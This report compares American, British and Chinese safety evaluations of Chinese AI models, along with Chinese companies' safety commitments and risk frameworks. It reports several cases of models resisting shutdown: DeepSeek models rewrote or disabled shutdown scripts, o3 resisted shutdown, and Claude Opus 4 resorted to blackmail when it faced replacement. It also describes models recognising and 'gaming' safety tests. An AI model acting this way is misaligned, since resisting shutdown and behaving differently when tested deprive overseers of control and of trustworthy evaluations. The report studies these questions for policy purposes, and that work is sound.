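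The choice of model and date explains more of the difference. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for V4 Pro in the week after its release, while Epoch's four-month estimate is an average over the leading open models of several months. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro and was closer to the frontier on CAISI's tests. UK AISI tested both models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro fell short of a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released.

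UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in V4 Pro. The model answers questions and solves short problems nearly as well as the leading models, but does much worse when it has to complete a long task alone. An index made up mostly of short public tests will therefore show a smaller lag for V4 Pro than one that relies more on long or private tasks. Lambert argues more generally in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number for the gap doesn't show which abilities the models have and which they lack.

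UK AISI cautions that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its estimate also describes models that had caught up with the frontier of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and the time open models had needed to match earlier systems is weak evidence of how soon they would match these two. Epoch AI's later figure for hacking, which its *Open-weight models* dates to October 2026, was 6 to 7 months.

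A lag in months also measures something different from a gap in points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an online tracker, put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 on a public index that much earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. If the leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag grows only as time passes without the slower side catching up.

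The testers also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the hacking lag had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. The WeirdML team thinks it has been growing since January 2025. Four months and eight months are both defensible figures for different models and abilities. A government that quotes either one without specifying the models and abilities it covers gives the other side a good reason to discount it.

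### How China received the reports

Searches found no direct reply from Chinese officials to any of CAISI's reports, though one may exist. Just before the Kimi K3 results came out, Chinese ministries had published plans for international cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *AI Under Heaven*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute newsletter by Alex Colville, describes heavy state media coverage that stressed openness and safety. People's Daily wrote that AI "should not be a solo performance by any one country". Officials' apparent silence about CAISI could mean that they thought the results broadly right, not worth answering, or awkward to discuss while promoting Chinese models abroad.

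Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported the Kimi K3 result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. The article, Shen's (2026) *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the agencies' scores without questioning them. A finding that a Chinese model is weak at hacking embarrasses its maker a little, but it undercuts the case for restricting the model, so readers sympathetic to Chinese industry have reason to accept the finding.

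Reports that build on CAISI's work have fared worse. *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study whose Chinese translation appeared on Huxiu, argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. On this view, a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it makes the dispute over whether Chinese models are four or eight months behind less important for safety than for national pride.

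CNAS is less careful with the evidence. It states in the present tense that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions", but the figure is for R1-0528, from CAISI's September 2025 report, and DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro. A test result applies only to the model version tested, so a Chinese critic would be right to object when an American report presents it as a lasting trait of the company.

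CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release. It complains that the three assessments published by June 2026 came weeks or months late, though the one on V4 Pro took a week. The Kimi K3 assessment, also finished in a week, had to base its overall rating on a single benchmark. A three-day deadline would produce even more limited evidence, which Beijing could dismiss more easily.

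The Chinese translation came out on September 2, 2026, under the name of the magazine Wenhua Zongheng. In their preface, which Huxiu carries, the editors attribute the study to "confrontational" thinking and say Americans are alarmed because cheap Chinese models threaten American control of the world's digital infrastructure. The translation keeps findings unflattering to DeepSeek, including the claim that R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as American models of similar ability. However, it puts "harmful" in quotation marks and adds that this was the American side's definition. Chinese readers therefore got the main American findings and a reason to distrust them, but no competing figures.

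Rival figures would not necessarily have helped the editors, because CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, had tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The developers have said as little about CAISI as the officials have, but one of them, Z.ai, has acted on a danger that CAISI had measured. Z.ai had published no hacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 the company held back the weights of the successor model, GLM-5.3, for safety testing after it proved better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai said it did so because of the model's abilities, and nothing public connects the decision to the American report.

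## The safety commitments of Chinese companies

When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, it did roughly what it had promised 20 months earlier. On December 24, 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and 16 other Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which include taking precautions with open-source models. CAICT, the government research institute that also tests Chinese models, drafted the text and published it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). A company's promise to test carefully affects how far foreign readers trust its later test results, and Western analysts have disagreed about what this promise is worth.

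The other signatories were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group; the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI; ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine; the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm; the security company 360; and two state telecom groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI arm). An English copy of the list gives DeepSeek's name as "Beijing DeepQuest". CAISI tested two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, but Moonshot is not on the list.

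### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. The first commits each company to name a person responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. The clause also commits companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt "appropriate" measures for open-source work.

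In the second clause, companies promise to red-team a model, or attack it to find its faults, before they release or update it. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The clause does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could keep this promise without testing for either. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which American companies accepted a year earlier, covers both and commits companies to red-teaming by outsiders as well as by their own staff.

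The third and fourth clauses cover more familiar computer security. Companies will look for "data poisoning", meaning corrupt material planted in training data, and will encrypt the data they hold and control access to it. They will also stage trial break-ins on their own systems and prepare an emergency plan. The fifth clause commits them to publishing their safety measures and their models' capabilities, limitations and possible risks. In the sixth, they promise to research frontier applications such as AI agents and robots, including their "uncontrollable elements", and to publish the findings.

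The text contains no deadlines or penalties. The baselines in the first clause come closest to a danger threshold, but each company sets its own, need not publish it, and promises no particular response if a model crosses it. In the preamble, the companies accept the oversight of "all stakeholders", but the text appoints no one to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a consultancy that follows Chinese AI safety, nevertheless called the commitments the strongest collective position taken by Chinese industry to date. It noted that they lacked binding enforcement, but described CAICT's follow-up as a sign of serious intent. CAICT had asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and test datasets.

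### The comparison with Seoul

Seven months before the Chinese text appeared, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though two more joined later. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which potential harms become "intolerable". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

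Singer (2025) compared the two texts for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. He found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risks | Companies set the point at which a risk becomes intolerable | None, only "baselines" that each company sets for itself |
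| Risks that a company cannot mitigate | No development or deployment | No provision |
| Date for publication | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Data and infrastructure security | Less detailed | Two full clauses |
| Open-source models | No specific line | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The Chinese text is stronger on open-source models, which matters because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and its developer cannot recall it. But it omits the promise to stop, the demanding part of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. He also says both sets of commitments promise red-teaming for severe threats, but the Chinese clause on testing doesn't name any such threats.

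The omission was not due to ignorance, since CAICT referred the signatories to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both built around thresholds, when it asked them for details in early 2025. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT also advised companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept, and gave OpenAI's risk levels as an example. Yet the same report summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the promise to stop.

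Singer argues for taking the Chinese commitments seriously more because of who backs them than because of how they are worded. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a voluntary industry pledge, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. If this pattern holds, a Chinese company has reason to treat even a vague promise as a sign that a law is coming. That would give the commitments some force within China, but a foreign reader still could not tell which companies were complying.

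### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025 CAICT and the AIIA opened a website on how companies were carrying out the commitments. Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT reports that disclosures from 18 companies yielded 43 typical practices, covering safety teams, risk management, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

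Assuming that only signatories disclosed, 18 of the 22 took part. At most five of those 18 could have been newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 reported something. That is a respectable response to a request that carried no penalty for ignoring it, but the disclosures contained little detail. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described them as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices that gave no detailed view of any one company.

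Some of the commitments are easier for outsiders to check than others. Without access to a company's premises and records, nobody abroad can tell whether it encrypts its data or rehearses break-ins. A safety team is easier to confirm, because its members may publish research or speak at conferences, but this doesn't show whether the team could delay a release. Transparency is the easiest to judge, because outsiders can see whether a company publishes information about a model's risks. For example, Z.ai has published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to inform the public of potential risks.

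An outsider can also check red-teaming indirectly, by testing the models that come out of it. DeepSeek had been a signatory for five months when it released R1-0528, the model that did so badly in CAISI's jailbreaking test. The result shows that whatever testing DeepSeek did failed to produce strong safeguards, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek skipped the testing it had promised. The commitments don't specify what a model must withstand, so a company could test a model, find that a common jailbreak works on it, release it anyway and still meet the commitments.

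A general disclosure is weak evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company can write one almost as easily. As an illustration, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careful, and that 90% of careful companies and 75% of careless ones would send CAICT a description of their practices. Receiving a description would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 55%. If 90% of careful companies but only 20% of careless ones could pass an outside test, a pass would raise the estimate from 50% to about 82%. The same reasoning applies whether or not the company is Chinese.

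CAICT seems to understand the problem. Its January 2026 report proposes sandbox trials and work with third parties as ways to ensure that companies' disclosures are true and effective. The report presents this as future work, as did CAICT's July 2025 announcement, which listed "test verification" among its next steps.

CAICT was already testing models from three of the signatories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, in the month of the disclosures. According to ChinAI, it has since invited companies to register for a first batch of 2026 assessments. Such tests could provide the check that the commitments now lack, but they would not be fully independent, because CAICT wrote the commitments and collects the disclosures, and its head, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of the AIIA.

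Other additions in 2026 concerned AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the AIIA collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests as Chinese authorities responded to the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed separate commitments on agent safety. China Daily reported in February 2026 that the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted the original commitments of 17 Chinese companies. This mention confirms that the commitments exist but does not show that any company has kept them.

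### The dispute over the second round

The July 2025 announcement also included a new text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It was released in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. The Chinese title uses the single word *anquan* for both safety and security, and the longer English title does not reflect a change in it.

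The framework has seven clauses, and the first five are essentially those of December 2024. The sixth now commits companies to preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define. The drafters may have had chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials in mind, since Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse them at the session where CAICT presented the framework. The revision also removed the references to agents, robots and uncontrollable elements, so the sixth clause is now stronger on people misusing AI but weaker on AI escaping human control. The seventh clause is new and commits companies to international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in assessing risks.

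AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described the framework as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". It added that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A published reply called the article highly misleading. It said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the first round.

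CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) republished with the full text, supports the reply on DeepSeek's absence. It lists no companies as signatories. The framework represents the members of CnAISDA, whose eight founders are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. Alibaba and Tencent were therefore also absent, and the announcement is not evidence that DeepSeek had gone back on any commitment. The only new company signatures that month came from the five firms that joined the original 17 on CAICT's website.

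The framework is a code of conduct with seven promises, not a work plan as the reply calls it. The plan, for further disclosures and test verification, takes up a sentence or two in the accompanying announcement. CAICT's 2026 report gives the number of companies that made disclosures but doesn't name them, so it doesn't establish whether DeepSeek had reported on its first commitments. DeepSeek probably had, since most signatories did.

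The reply also doesn't address the article's more serious charge, that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. It cites disclosures made under the AIIA's commitments, but a company could describe its safety team and emergency plan in full without having set a threshold for intolerable risk, as the Seoul commitments require. The AI Frontiers article is partly responsible for the confusion, because it moves from one set of commitments to the other within a paragraph that began with DeepSeek. The charge also covers very few companies, since Concordia AI counted only three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text in early 2025. It may well be correct, and nothing in CAICT's account of the disclosures contradicts it, but it is little evidence about the other companies on the AIIA's list, most of which never made the Seoul commitments.

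### The same test for American companies

The American record on voluntary commitments also has flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies had followed up on the 2023 American commitments. It concluded that companies that make public commitments should disclose how they meet them, and that outsiders should be able to verify the disclosures. Concordia AI makes much the same complaint about the Chinese disclosures.

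Responses to a July 2025 safety questionnaire also did not divide along national lines. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent it to seven companies. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI answered, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. Answering takes little effort, and the answers are self-reported. But if not answering counts against DeepSeek, it should also count against the other three.

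Anthropic is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, the kind of public commitment that Fearon calls tying one's hands. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop systems whose risks the company cannot mitigate. Continuing development because a rival is close is hard to reconcile with that promise. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that an American company will keep a pledge to stop only until stopping puts the company at a disadvantage.

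Outsiders could see Anthropic's reversal, however, because its pledge had been specific. If a signatory of the Chinese commitments loosened its private baselines, nobody outside the company would know. No Chinese company has conspicuously broken the AIIA commitments, partly because they contain so little that a company could visibly break. A broken promise may be better evidence of a company's intentions than a promise too vague to break.

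Leading American companies also allow more outside testing. UK AISI has tested Anthropic's models, and according to CAICT's own report, the independent evaluator METR has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A reader who gives those companies more credit than the AIIA's signatories may simply be responding to better evidence. That reader would have no grounds for giving the same credit to an American company that publishes little and allows no outside testing.

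Some doubts about the Chinese commitments concern their origin. Responding to Singer's article, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argued that the Communist Party's plans to make AI a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. It also argued that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

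The objection about safety is partly about what the word means, and the Chinese record supports it. CAICT's testing program covers content safety, data security and ethics, so a model can fail for producing politically unacceptable text as well as dangerous instructions. American readers can't assume that "safety testing" in a Chinese disclosure means testing whether a model will help with weapons.

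The argument about the Party's influence is less conclusive. Singer sees the same closeness between companies and the state as a reason to expect the commitments to matter, because companies in China tend to follow a ministry's lead. State pressure could make a company test more carefully, or keep quiet about what the tests found. Critics who treat government backing only as a reason for distrust are discounting the promises because they are Chinese. They can fairly ask to see the test results, which American companies should also provide.

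Most of the criticism would apply to companies from any country. AI Frontiers faulted compliance everywhere before singling out the Chinese signatories, and Concordia AI objected to disclosures because they were generic, not because they were Chinese. CAISI has a clearer national interest than either, but it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking after testing the model itself. This evidence suggests that Chinese companies' commitments are discounted more for lack of verification than for nationality, though a few analysts and one government agency are a small sample of American opinion.

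China seems to discount American evidence less than one might expect. CAICT's January 2026 report cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for adding stronger safeguards to their most advanced models, and does not question their claims. It also accepts alarming results from American testers, including that OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials by Palisade Research, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced replacement. Accepting these figures proves little about CAICT's fairness, since a Chinese institute loses nothing by believing that American models misbehave. But CAICT presents them as evidence about frontier models in general, including those its own signatories are trying to build.

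## Chinese frontier-risk frameworks and their published results

The AIIA commitments set no threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous. In July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed them, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework that sets such thresholds. The laboratory also tested models against them and published the results, giving foreign readers findings to judge as well as promises.

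### Red lines and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sorts models into three zones. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone, below the yellow lines, while continuing to monitor it. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

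In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) assigns a model to a risk zone based on where and under what controls it runs (the deployment environment), who or what might cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model can do that the harm requires (the enabling capability). For example, a model that can write working exploits poses less risk on a company's isolated test network than on a public service open to anonymous users. Considering all three factors is sensible, but it makes the verdict harder to check from abroad. An American laboratory could rerun the exploit test and still disagree about the zone because it made different assumptions about the attackers.

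Version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines for cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Many of its procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor how people use the model, and withdraw a release. Developers of open-weight models can do none of this once they release the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for developers of open models to act at lower levels of model capability, and adds a fourth factor, society's resilience to the harm.

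Three of the eight contributors to this open-weight framework work for Z.ai, which connects the framework to real release decisions but also lets the company help write its own standard. The contributors leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The omission is convenient for Z.ai, which publishes its weights, though the contributors promise to add the risk if the evidence changes.

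### What the Shanghai tests found

The July 2025 technical report covered seven areas: cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research outside human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Shanghai AI Lab found no model across a red line in any of them.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | No model crossed the yellow line |
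| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they were generally the most capable models of the time.

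The laboratory said that it could not rule out yellow for biological risk without more detailed study (last row of the table), though few outsiders could have contradicted it if it had declared the models green. A suspicious American reader would discount its "no red line crossed" result because a state-backed laboratory might want to make Chinese models look safe, but the biological result counts against that suspicion.

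A year after the 2025 report, CAISI and UK AISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, so the report's hacking result is no longer good evidence about current models. The laboratory released an update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in February 2026. It uses more complex hacking scenarios and examines whether models can persuade other models. It also looks at "mis-evolution", in which an AI agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce these dangers. But it updates only five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks, where the first report gave the least reassurance.

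Shanghai AI Lab also has no power over the companies whose models it rates. If it puts a model from DeepSeek or OpenAI in the yellow zone, the company does not have to do anything.

### The standards committee and the compulsory filing

A second Chinese framework has a similar name but closer ties to the government. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in September 2024 with the stated aim of promoting consensus among governments, companies and researchers on preventing AI risks. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reports that version 2.0 came out during China's 2025 national cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before a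 meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump.

These documents describe risks and recommend responses, but they report no test results, and companies don't have to follow them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 "not a binding regulatory document" but a useful indication of how Chinese policy experts think about AI risk, and possibly a preview of technical standards and regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without passing new binding laws. Version 3.0 is part of the same series, so it is presumably guidance too, unless a regulator turns parts of it into a compulsory standard.

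Beijing's concern about the most extreme AI risks has been changing. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought the government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it. By November, the government was warning that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

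China requires a check before release, but it mainly covers risks other than frontier risks. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, which include most chatbots. Under TC260's 2024 technical requirements, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The risks fall under five headings: political and other content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

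China's compulsory tests are largely about content, so a chatbot could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The filing is therefore not evidence that a Chinese model is safe in the sense that CAISI or Shanghai AI Lab uses the word. The content focus of the compulsory tests is also not a reason to dismiss Shanghai AI Lab's own tests as censorship.

### A Beijing index of American and Chinese models

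Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is a third source of Chinese results. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces it with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyber offense, biological, chemical and loss of control. Concordia uses public benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or answers honestly. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is highest for models with high capability and low safety.

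A simplified version of such an index would multiply the capability score by the share of harmful requests that get through. A strong model that scores 80 on capability and blocks 90% of harmful requests would have a risk of 8, while a weaker one that scores 50 and blocks 40% would have a risk of 30. But if the strong model has open weights and somebody removes its safeguards, its risk rises to 80. Such an index measures the model as its developer released it, so it understates the risk of open-weight models.

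Concordia found that the highest Risk Index recorded had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offense and 17% for chemical risks. The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, except in loss of control. Grok, from the American company xAI, stood out for getting worse in loss of control, as did Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, in biological risks.

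A Beijing consultancy rated two American companies' models among the safest in the world, which would be surprising if the consultancy were biased toward Chinese industry.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai in July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17–50% the year before, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may be real, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability that April. Part may also come from the new version, if it changed the tests or the formula. Scoring some older models with both versions would separate the two effects.

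### DeepSeek under Chinese and Western tests

The tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro are the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two countries' testers. CAISI and UK AISI tested the version released in April 2026. DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to test the next version, released on August 13, and the results came out in late November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that the two sides agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

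Concordia found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only a limited ability to self-replicate or deceive its creators, and that its safety had improved substantially since April. It also warned that a technically skilled user could get around the safeguards. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Concordia ran the model without added guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. These were scripted tests, and nobody had seen the model do this in ordinary use.

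Where the Western tests overlap with Concordia's, their results point in the same direction. CAISI's July report found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, apparently including DeepSeek's V4, but many more than the American models. If V4 had weak safeguards against such questions in the spring, that is consistent with Concordia's finding that the August version was much safer. CAISI also wrote that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, and Concordia gives the same warning.

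The size of the findings is harder to compare. CAISI and UK AISI mostly measured V4 Pro's capabilities, while the published accounts of Concordia's test focus on the model's behavior. Neither Western agency has published a shutdown test of V4 Pro to compare with the 40%. Concordia also used black-box access, judging the model only by its answers, although the weights were available to download.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree less about V4 Pro's general ability than CAISI's report suggested. CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's benchmark scores, but DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", as Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. The two estimates therefore differ by two to five months, and UK AISI's estimates for hacking fall mostly between them.

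In Concordia's 2025 monitoring report, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to 31 jailbreaking methods. CAISI's test that September had also found DeepSeek's R1-0528 less resistant to jailbreaking than U.S. models. The two tests' scores can't be compared directly, because the result depends on how the scores are calculated. If a score averages over all 31 methods, a model that resists 29 of them and fails completely on two still gets about 94 out of 100, while a tester who reports only the most effective attack would give it zero.

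The largest apparent numerical conflict concerns GPT-5, an American model. Concordia and CAISI both used Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, in 2025. Concordia's highest score for any model was 40.0, while CAISI reported 73.5% for GPT-5. Concordia's report includes GPT-5 on other tests, and if Concordia also ran it on Cybench, the two results differ by at least 33 points.

| Subject | Chinese finding | American or British finding | Agreement |
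|---|---|---|---|
| V4's distance from the frontier | DeepSeek: 3–6 months | CAISI: about 8 months; UK AISI: mostly 5–7 in hacking | Same direction, CAISI's figure larger |
| Safeguards of open models | Concordia: skilled users can bypass them | CAISI: users can remove them | Full |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, 2025 | Concordia: GPT and Claude best | CAISI: American models far ahead of DeepSeek | Same direction, different scales |
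| Cybench, 2025 | Concordia: no model above 40.0 | CAISI: GPT-5 at 73.5% | Large difference in size |
| V4 Pro's resistance to shutdown | Concordia: 40% without guardrails | None published | No comparison possible |

The Cybench gap probably comes from differences in elicitation, such as a smaller token budget, fewer attempts or simpler tools. The two testers may also have used different selections of the exercises. National bias is a poor explanation, because Chinese models also scored no higher than 40 in Concordia's tests, and Concordia had no obvious reason to make all of them look weak. The gap would still matter to any agreement based on thresholds. If two governments had set a warning line at 50% on Cybench, GPT-5 would have crossed it in the American results but not in Concordia's.

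A second Chinese test supports the shutdown finding. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun's figure was almost the same as Concordia's, although DeepSeek had paid Concordia and gave Fangcun no money, computing resources or special access. The models and tests differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it does not suggest that DeepSeek bought a more favorable result.

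The drop from 39% to 2% also shows how easily comparisons of such figures can mislead. In Palisade Research's tests, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials after being told to allow it. Comparing that result with DeepSeek's 39% would make the Chinese model look more than five times as likely to resist, but DeepSeek's rate in the more similar test was 2%.

### Models that recognize a test

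All these results have a weakness unrelated to nationality, called "evaluation awareness", which is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured whether models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu recognize that they are being tested. It used an Anthropic test in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80%. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. According to dnoticias.pt, a Fudan University study in November 2026 also found that leading Chinese and Western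 models could recognize safety tests. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to know it was being tested.

A model's ability to recognize tests weakens reassuring results the most. If a model behaves well only in situations it identifies as tests, a clean report from Concordia or CAISI is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Alarming results are harder to interpret. A model that resists shutdown in a scenario it identifies as fictional might just be continuing the story, in which case the 40% figure would overstate the danger, or it might also resist in a real situation. Capability tests are less affected because a model can't solve a hard exercise by recognizing it as a test, though it could deliberately fail one.

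### What American readers do with the results

American officials seem to cite Chinese safety tests rarely, if ever. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists its own evaluations and Z.ai's published scores as sources, but no results from Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia. This is weak evidence of distrust, because CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it, so it has little need for anyone else's results. Chinese results would be more useful on subjects CAISI does not test, such as resistance to shutdown.

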